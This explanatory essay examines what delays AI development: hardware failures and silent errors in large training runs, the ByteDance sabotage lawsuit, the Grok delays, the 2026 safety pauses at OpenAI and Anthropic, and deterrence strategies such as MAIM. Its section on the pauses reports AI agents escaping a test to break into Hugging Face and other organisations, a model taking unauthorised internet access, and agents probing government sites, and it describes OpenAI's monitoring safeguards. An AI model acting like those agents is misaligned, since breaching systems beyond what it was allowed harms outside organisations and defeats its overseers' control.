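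At 100,000 GPUs, failures are more frequent and restarts take longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, 8 minutes in every 18 are left for training, which gives the 44 per cent in the table. The true figure would be a little lower, because this leaves out time spent saving and repeating work.

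Their solution is to divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue, and the group then copies the current state of the model from them. This reduces the time the whole job is stopped from 10 minutes to 3. The amount of data in each step now varies, so they checked whether this made the model worse. They found no significant harm, but they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

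The time saved by restarting only the failed part also depends heavily on the 18-minute figure. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute restarts would leave about 80 per cent of the time for training, even without any new method. The larger cluster failed almost three times as often per GPU, perhaps because its equipment was newer or because it spanned several buildings. If engineers can lower that rate, as Meta did after Llama 3, restarting only the failed part will save much less time.

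An earlier figure from Meta suggests that reliability depends on more than size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites it as 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, Llama 3's training would have stopped every half hour, about six times as often as it did. Extrapolating from a small cluster's failure rate can therefore make the forecast for a large one much too pessimistic.

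### Errors that nobody notices

Crashes cause little delay because a person or program notices them at once. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. In 72 per cent of them, an error message or something similar pointed to the fault. Another 17 per cent were restarts that engineers made on purpose, mostly to change the code. The remaining 11 per cent gave no clear signal. For example, a job might hang and produce no output until a timer ran out after 30 or 60 minutes. One such case took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

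The most troublesome errors are silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates and the job carries on. Because the GPUs combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread to all of them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and that Google expected a case every week or two while training its Gemini models.

On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 of 678 interruptions involved corrupted or invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to deal with invalid numbers, but less than two minutes for each of the other problems that Wan and colleagues timed.

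A silent error also wastes more time than a crash because the job has to repeat all the work done since the error, not just the work since the last save. In the Llama 3 example, a crash wastes about 13 minutes, 3 for repeated work and 10 for the restart. If an error goes unnoticed for two days and engineers go back to a checkpoint from before it, they lose as much time as about 220 crashes would waste. Six errors like that in 54 days would take up 22 per cent of the run, more than all 419 interruptions together. Meta's effective training time was over 90 per cent, so its six known cases must have wasted far less time than this.

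Not every silent error needs such a drastic remedy, because training can often tolerate a few wrong numbers. Wan and colleagues point out that this tolerance also makes the errors harder to detect. They found that the chip maker's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of faulty cases. Published counts of silent errors are therefore minimums, as are counts of sabotage.

Training can also lose time by running slowly, which people can miss and which effective training time does not measure. One slow GPU can hold back thousands of others while the job appears to be working normally. In two ByteDance runs on 9,600 GPUs, engineers kept improving the code during training, and the runs ended at 1.25 and 1.58 times their starting speeds. Each change required a restart that took about a minute. Because these restarts let engineers speed up training, counting them as failures would overstate the time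 lost to failures.

A small mistake in the code can also delay training more than all the hardware failures combined. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers. Part of the program used the wrong number format, and correcting it made training 13.7 per cent faster. If nobody had noticed the mistake, a 90-day run would have taken 102 days, with no failure recorded in the logs.

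People's mistakes cause many of the crashes too. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents of three kinds in large jobs over one month, and 47 came from the code or settings of the people training the model. Most were errors in how a program used memory. A broken chip can produce the same error message, so an engineer cannot tell human error from hardware failure by the message alone. In another case, a diagnostic program changed a setting on ByteDance's GPUs and left them running more slowly.

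### The bug in GPT-4.5

OpenAI staff described a rare error of this kind in a talk about training GPT-4.5. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the talk, quotes them on a crash that happened once in every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss", but they kept looking for the cause. Most of the run used code written specially for GPUs, but OpenAI used PyTorch, a standard software library, for a few operations where speed mattered little.

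According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, the bug involved one of these fallbacks, a function that adds up numbers. It produced wrong results without warning, and engineers had to work hard to find it. The two accounts don't quite match, since engineers would notice a crash. Perhaps the bug sometimes stopped the run and at other times only corrupted a result.

There seems to be no public figure for how much time the staff lost to the bug. Ignoring it might have been harmless or might have damaged the model, and they could not know which until they understood it. They also said that when a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. A team will therefore lose time to false alarms if it stops for every warning, but if it never stops, it will eventually train for weeks on bad numbers.

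According to the same talk, OpenAI's status tracker at one point estimated that the run would take about two years. The estimate came down as engineers solved problems and the run sped up. Someone who took the two-year estimate as the baseline would conclude that the run finished well ahead of schedule despite its bugs.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage in AI training is against an intern at ByteDance. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed it had fired the intern for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models.

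ByteDance then sued the former intern, a doctoral student, in a Beijing district court. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, and said it had dismissed the intern in August. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) reports that the court accepted the case. No ruling appears to have become public, so the allegations remain unproven.

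ByteDance said the interference had affected a research project in its commercial technology team but not its official projects or other business. Rumours put the losses at millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated", according to Firstpost. The company had reason to play down the losses when reassuring customers and investors that its main models were safe, but to emphasise them when claiming damages.

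At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the $1.1 million claim would pay for 550,000 GPU-hours, which is a little over two days on a 9,600-GPU cluster or about 23 days on 1,000 GPUs. The claim may also cover staff time and other costs, so the computing loss could be smaller. A research team could lose weeks this way, but if the company's account is right, work on its main models was not delayed.

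ByteRobust would treat harmful code the same way whether someone wrote it deliberately or by mistake. If a restart does not fix a problem, the system returns to an earlier version of the code, and the team responsible examines the change later. This can limit delays from both sabotage and error.

### Late models and their causes

Outsiders usually get much less information when a whole model is late. Apart from the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced for safety reasons, the best-documented delay of 2026 is that of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought early in the year.

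SpaceX had planned to link three data centre campuses into one cluster to train the next Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that signals took too long to travel between Colossus 1, in Memphis, and the other sites, and that the sites' chips did not match. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* adds that the other two campuses were more than ten miles away and that Colossus 1 contained several generations of chips. The faster chips had to wait for the slower ones, for the same reason that thousands of GPUs wait for one that has failed.

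The effect may have been large. Bug cites a report in The Information that Colossus achieved about 11 per cent of its theoretical computing speed, while competing laboratories reached 40 per cent. If the two figures are accurate and comparable, a training run on Colossus would take more than three and a half times as long as on a rival cluster with the same theoretical speed. Meta's engineers calculated a smaller loss even for 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes.

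A company can link data centres despite the distance between them. In Meta's network, a signal between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building, so that only the exchange between copies had to cross the slower links. OpenAI also used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. SpaceX might have solved its problem with more work, but it decided Colossus 1 was worth more rented out.

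The next model, Grok 5, was late and had no announced release date in June 2026, according to Omni's *Källor*, a Swedish summary of the Bloomberg report. The failed link is a plausible cause, but there are others. In March Musk admitted that xAI needed rebuilding, and Electrek (2026) reported that 10 of its 12 co-founders had left. Musk suggested that the departures were deliberate. Demand for Grok was also falling, with app downloads down from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, so the company had less reason to hurry. It isn't possible to tell from the public reports how much of the delay was due to each cause.

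An outage in September probably caused far less delay. A failure at the Memphis computing centre on 3 September took Grok offline for more than three hours and affected other companies that use the site, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. The company apologised but did not give a cause. If the outage also stopped a 90-day training run, it would have lengthened the run by less than 1 per cent, unless it damaged equipment or checkpoints.

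Some models are late even though nothing has broken. In May 2025, Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, because engineers struggled to improve it substantially (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). If the model was harder to improve than Meta had expected, this was a slip and not a delay in the strict sense.

The trouble at Colossus 1 may not have delayed the field. SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic, one of its rivals, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could use the chips that were hard to use for Grok, so xAI's loss may have brought Anthropic's next model forward.

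## What the 2026 pauses at AI developers show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately paused some of their own work. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, did things nobody had authorised. The chips still worked, so the pauses were more like the stand-downs after a rocket failure than like a crashed training job. But regulators monitored SpaceX's investigation, while the AI companies decided for themselves when to restart. The companies are also the main source for the dates of the pauses.

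### What stopped and for how long

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. From OpenAI's side, this was an accident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives feedback on the results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run, while smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

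OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The company did not say when the hold on the largest run began. The hold lasted ten days if counted from the announcement, or 38 days if counted from 21 July, the date on which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI disclosed the attack.

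OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. This time the company halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. According to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh dates the incident to 2 September, which may be a misprint for 20.

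An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, instead dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and everything else on the 25th. Most of the halted work would then have been idle for six days instead of 11.

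On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of unauthorised behaviour. No new release date appears to be public. If the model was never going to be fit for release in October, this was only a slip in the schedule.

Anthropic's pauses followed its disclosure on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Reuters reported that the company had paused cyber evaluations by outside partners for "several weeks" and had briefly paused its own. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*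 says that some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

The table puts these pauses beside Anthropic's later postponement of its next model, which had a different origin.

| Company | What stopped | What prompted it | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and a test result | Two weeks, dates unpublished | Smaller runs, other research, products |
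| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August, start unpublished | Smaller runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of top models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | Security testing |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | No end date known | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks | Its own tests, after a short break |
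| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | Other RL |
| Anthropic | First training stage of its next model | No incident, the company says | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research |

### Two reasons for one pause

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the Hugging Face incident and a test result. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards. This second reason was a concern that the model might be better at hacking than OpenAI was prepared for, rather than an error or accident.

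The order of events might show which of the two causes led to the pause. The Associated Press dates the first halt to July. If the two-week pause began on 21 July, it ended on 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced Astra's abilities, and the incident is the more likely cause. But OpenAI may have known about those abilities before the announcement. The cause is clearer for some of the other restrictions. OpenAI says it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools because of the finding on 7 August.

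OpenAI's explanations differ in emphasis. Forlini reported that on 18 August the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the first explanation, because a pause resulting from a policy looks better than one resulting from a loss of control.

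Suppose the incident and the Astra finding would each have been enough to make OpenAI pause for the same two weeks of security work. Removing either one would not have shortened the pause, so by the strict definition neither caused any delay, although together they caused two weeks of it. The separate delays therefore add up to less than the total, whereas in Daedalus 2, the student rocket experiment, they added up to more.

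The Astra finding would probably have led to a pause somewhat later, in which case the incident mostly brought forward work OpenAI was going to need anyway.

Anthropic's slowdown also had more than one cause. The company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. It announced this together with its response to the July incidents, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that the effort started in early April, so the incidents cannot have caused its first four months.

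### A delay the company chose

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The main reasons he gave, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

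If a forced delay is one in which work cannot continue, none of the pauses in the table was forced. OpenAI could have continued training the day after the Hugging Face attack, whereas CERN could not run a collider with wrecked magnets. A more useful test is whether the company would have stopped without a particular event. OpenAI probably would not have halted its top models in September without the unauthorised internet access. It slowed Astra because a test result triggered a rule it had first published in 2023. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, so it had no such rule by November and the postponement was a new decision.

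The July incidents may still have contributed indirectly. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. A company that has just learned this is more likely to raise its standards. But protecting weights from theft was a separate problem, which Anthropic had been working on since the spring. The blogger thezvi argues more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage on principle and is sometimes forced to act in ways that are not obvious from outside.

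A total of the time AI developers lost to accidents in 2026 should exclude these six weeks, or at least count them separately. They are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the true delay could be close to zero.

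Some evidence for the delay predates the announcement. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". As Tech Trenches notes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably did postpone something, but this does not show that the company would have been ready in November.

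The finished model may be less than six weeks late. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some, but not all, of the delay. Researchers who test ideas on small models in December may have a better plan when the large run starts.

### Whether a pause shows up in capability data

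Anthropic's summer pause suggests that outsiders may struggle to detect a pause by looking for a dip in the progress of AI models. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Some of Anthropic's training environments were probably still paused then, or had been until shortly before, but this became public only when the company announced it 12 days later.

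Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it rises about 0.5 points in two weeks and 1.6 in six. Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in, which can move a score by up to one point, equivalent to almost four weeks of progress. These revisions could therefore completely hide the effect of OpenAI's two-week pause, and even the effect of a six-week delay would be only slightly larger than the largest revisions.

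Scores also vary around the trend from one model to the next. If they typically fall about two points above or below it, an analyst would need about 64 releases after the pause to detect a permanent drop of half a point with reasonable confidence. Six or seven would be enough to detect a drop of 1.6 points, but only if nothing else had changed the trend.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, another Associated Press report, describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was given access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Suppose a company's index score rose at 14 points a year and then at 28. The company could stop for six weeks and be back on its old trend six weeks after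 restarting. Extending the old trend would then show no delay, although the company would be six weeks behind where it could have been.

The index can also miss a pause because it measures models, not the work that goes into them. A company can release a model on the planned date with less training, so the pause slightly lowers the model's score instead of delaying its release. If another company releases a better model during the pause, the best score in the index still rises on schedule.

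Internal records would be much more useful. Evaluators with access to a company's training logs and pre-pause schedule could measure the delay directly, though they would still have to judge whether the schedule was realistic.

### Costs that continue after work restarts

The safeguards that OpenAI added may eventually delay it more than the pause did. Its monitoring system uses AI to look for signs of unauthorised activity as a model works, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than to adjust its parameters.

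How much monitoring slows a project depends on how much of the project's computing is monitored inference. RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before training can reward it. The table assumes that the company has a fixed number of chips and that monitoring takes some of them away from other work. The last column shows the amount of planned work after which monitoring has delayed the project as much as a two-week pause would.

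| Share of computing that is monitored inference | Extra computing needed | Added to a 90-day run | Planned work before it costs two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 18 days | 70 days |
| Half | 10% | 9 days | 140 days |
| A tenth | 2% | Under 2 days | 700 days |

A company can buy more chips to keep monitoring from slowing its other work. Engineers may also make monitoring cheaper, and OpenAI says its cost already varies substantially between jobs. For comparison, experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would occupy a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for 20 to 75 hours, so the investigation itself was a small, temporary expense.

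False alarms add to the lasting delay. Under the new rules, when monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A training run that lost three hours a week this way would lose about 2 per cent of its time. The monitoring may also save time by catching a problem early enough to prevent a longer halt.

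The Associated Press reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. An 11-day halt every three months would take up 12 per cent of the time, more than monitoring would take in the middle row of the table. Pauses that frequent would act like a general slowdown.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work are exempt. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

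A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model lets them work 10 per cent faster, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over one day, and a 90-day wait by about eight. If the new model makes them 50 per cent faster, the delays rise to almost five days and a month. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes modestly to research, and far more once AI speeds research up a great deal, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most needed.

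Moving staff also slows research, but that delay is harder to measure. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. If they stay on those projects after January, research on new capabilities could remain slower long after the six weeks end.

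### What the companies say it cost them

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay could use up about half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that one rival, Google, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

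The companies have reasons to emphasise these sacrifices. Amodei announced the delay in an essay arguing for laws that would bind every leading developer, and a company that has already made a sacrifice can more easily argue that others should have to do the same. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules let established companies shut out smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also presented the sacrifice as worth making for public confidence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

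Companies have reasons to play down the setbacks from a pause when they address customers and investors. On 18 August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The same week, its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, which also described the growth of the company's business, stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Both statements can be true, because the pause delayed frontier research while sales continued.

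Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. This warning is better evidence than the essay because a company about to sell shares has little reason to make itself look weaker. But prospectuses usually list every risk that lawyers can identify, so the warning shows that these effects were possible and gives little indication of their size.

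Investors did not seem to regard the delay as costly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, as the blog Tech Trenches points out. The blog also lists Anthropic's autumn releases, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Delaying pretraining in November could not have affected those models, and any lost sales would come later, when the next model was due.

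Holding back a finished model may delay customers' access more than it delays research. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. If the company could use Mythos internally during those months, it lost sales and reputation but little research time, and the models that followed may hardly have been delayed.

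How much Anthropic's six-week pause delays the field depends on how close its nearest rival is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to safety problems in the autumn. If so, neither fell behind the other, though both may have lost ground to Google. If Google had also stopped for six weeks, the field would probably have lost the full six weeks, unless a Chinese developer caught up.

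## What forecasts and deterrence proposals assume about AI

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but a war or a ban could delay AI for years. Anyone forecasting when advanced AI will arrive has to decide whether to allow for such events. Some policy researchers want governments to deter one another from rushing ahead by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Forecasters and strategists both have to assume how long a disruption would delay AI, and they have little direct evidence.

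### Multiplying the odds

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a contest essay, is unusually explicit about how disruption affects a forecast. It is useful here for its method, not as a current forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must all go right by 2043 and estimate a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have gone right. Five are technical, such as cheap enough computing and good enough robots. The other five require avoiding "derailment", a disruption that pushes arrival past the deadline.

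The table gives their figures for derailment. The last row multiplies each column.

| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay that early AGIs cause or advise | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

The five technical steps alone give a probability of about 1.1 per cent for transformative AI by 2043. The risk of derailment cuts this by more than three-fifths, to 0.4 per cent, but the forecast would be very low even without that risk.

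Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year at 75 per cent, which gives a 30 per cent chance of derailment by war. Most of the risk comes from Taiwan, where the company TSMC made all the advanced AI chips at the time. A panel of six forecasters with strong records had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14 per cent over five years, or 36 per cent over fifteen if the risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, then raised their estimate because they thought a country close to AGI would frighten its rivals into attacking.

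The evidence for the other figures is weaker. The estimate for depressions counts the Great Depression as the only one in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology. This suggests a 10 per cent chance of another in 20 years, and the estimate assumes that half of such depressions would derail AGI. The 70 per cent figure for regulation is a guess, though it lowers the total as much as the figure for war does.

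Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider sabotage only as part of war. They think several sides might wreck Taiwan's chip factories during an invasion, and that a frightened rival might attack AI companies. They give no separate figure for an accident or a serious error at an AI company. An accident could still affect their forecast by leading to new regulation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for reactors under construction.

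### Whether the figures can be combined

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one already takes the earlier ones into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs do, but they estimated war, pandemics and depressions mostly from separate records and forecasts, and these disasters can cause one another. A war over Taiwan could bring on a depression, so avoiding the war also lowers the risk of depression.

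If we treat the five figures as separate estimates, the chance of avoiding all five disruptions for the 2043 deadline could range from 15 per cent, if no two ever happened together, to 70 per cent, if the rarer ones happened only in the same cases as the most common ones. Some may be alternatives to each other. War, for example, may be more likely without regulation, because a government that restrains its AI companies gives rivals less reason to attack them.

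Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for derailment depend on their 2043 deadline, so they are a poor measure of delay. A war that delays AI by five years would count as derailment if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2040, but not if it would have arrived in 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043 at all, it will probably be in the last few years before the deadline, so even a short delay would often count as derailment.

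They put the chance that war will not derail AI by 2100 at 90 per cent, higher than for 2043, because AI would have decades to recover. The chance of at least one severe war by 2100 would be more than 80 per cent if the yearly risk stayed at the level they assume for the first two decades, so most of the wars in this forecast delay AI without preventing it.

An earlier arrival date also leaves less time for things to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the chance of derailment. At a constant rate, a 40 per cent chance of severe war over 20 years is equivalent to about 12 per cent over five.

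### Forecasts that leave disruption out

A forecaster can estimate when AI would arrive if work continued as fast as the technology allowed. This conditional forecast is a natural baseline for measuring a delay. A forecast that allows for wars and bans already includes some expected delay, so the delay from a real war would look too short when measured against it.

Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still publish different probabilities if one of them counts only the technical steps. For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a probability of 57 per cent for the technical steps alone and 41 per cent in their full forecast. Readers can mistake such a difference for a disagreement about technology.

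To convert a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a forecaster needs to know how likely each disruption is and how much delay it would cause. For example, a 40 per cent chance of a war that would cause a five-year delay adds two years on average. Forecasters can take the probabilities from polls and prediction markets, but estimates of the delays are much harder to find.

### Threatening a rival's project

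In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, might build weapons that no rival could resist. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Other governments would fear both outcomes, so the three expect them to threaten to disable such a project before it succeeds. A state that took the threat seriously would not try for dominance.

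*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how this could work and answers several critics. Its main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A rival would begin with limited interference as a warning and turn to more severe attacks if the project continued. Governments would also discuss their limits with one another and eventually allow inspections of data centres.

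The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still retaliate after an attack. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project itself rather than on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments found a more stable arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a state that is racing wants to slow only its adversary.

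### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM can work only if governments know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that finding this out is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the most advanced AI work, gives some reasons. A model that improves at programming in general probably also improves at AI research, so there may be no separate project to watch for. Foreign governments also have to judge progress from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and a model can gain abilities after training.

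Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have every reason to spy on rival AI work. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast the attacker moves. A government that needs three months to detect a recursion and decide to attack could delay one that takes a year, but not one that takes two months. Bombing Iran's enrichment plants had a similar limit, because it could not undo the enrichment Iran had already finished.

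Inspections would help, but the case for them is circular, according to the MIRI essay. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, yet without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide enough information at first, and inspections to follow as both sides come to prefer them to an unrestrained race.

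It's also unclear how much automation should trigger an attack. AI is already speeding up research gradually, as METR found at Anthropic, so there is no obvious day on which a rival should act. The MIRI essay warns that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, while AI might take over research so gradually that the two sides disagreed about whether it had happened.

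### What sabotage could achieve

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

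An attacker could slow the leading project without hitting every target, but a company that lost one data centre could move its most important training run to another and postpone other work. The attack would then reduce the company's total computing power without delaying its next model by much, just as the idle centrifuges at Natanz may have lessened the effect of Stuxnet.

Sabotage of the software might cause even less delay. The MIRI essay points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a checkpoint from before the interference. For attacks on hardware, the essay cites Stuxnet, which it says probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within reach. AI chips would be harder to disable together, since they differ in type and belong to different organisations.

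The essay's author has also watched exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. The author admits that the sample is small. The exercises are better evidence of what the players and organisers expect than of what real attacks would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because the state would have to divert resources from research to protect its project. If it diverted a fifth of those resources and research slowed in proportion, two years of work would take two and a half. A six-month delay would be a much weaker result than preventing the project from succeeding.

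### Whether the threat would deter anyone

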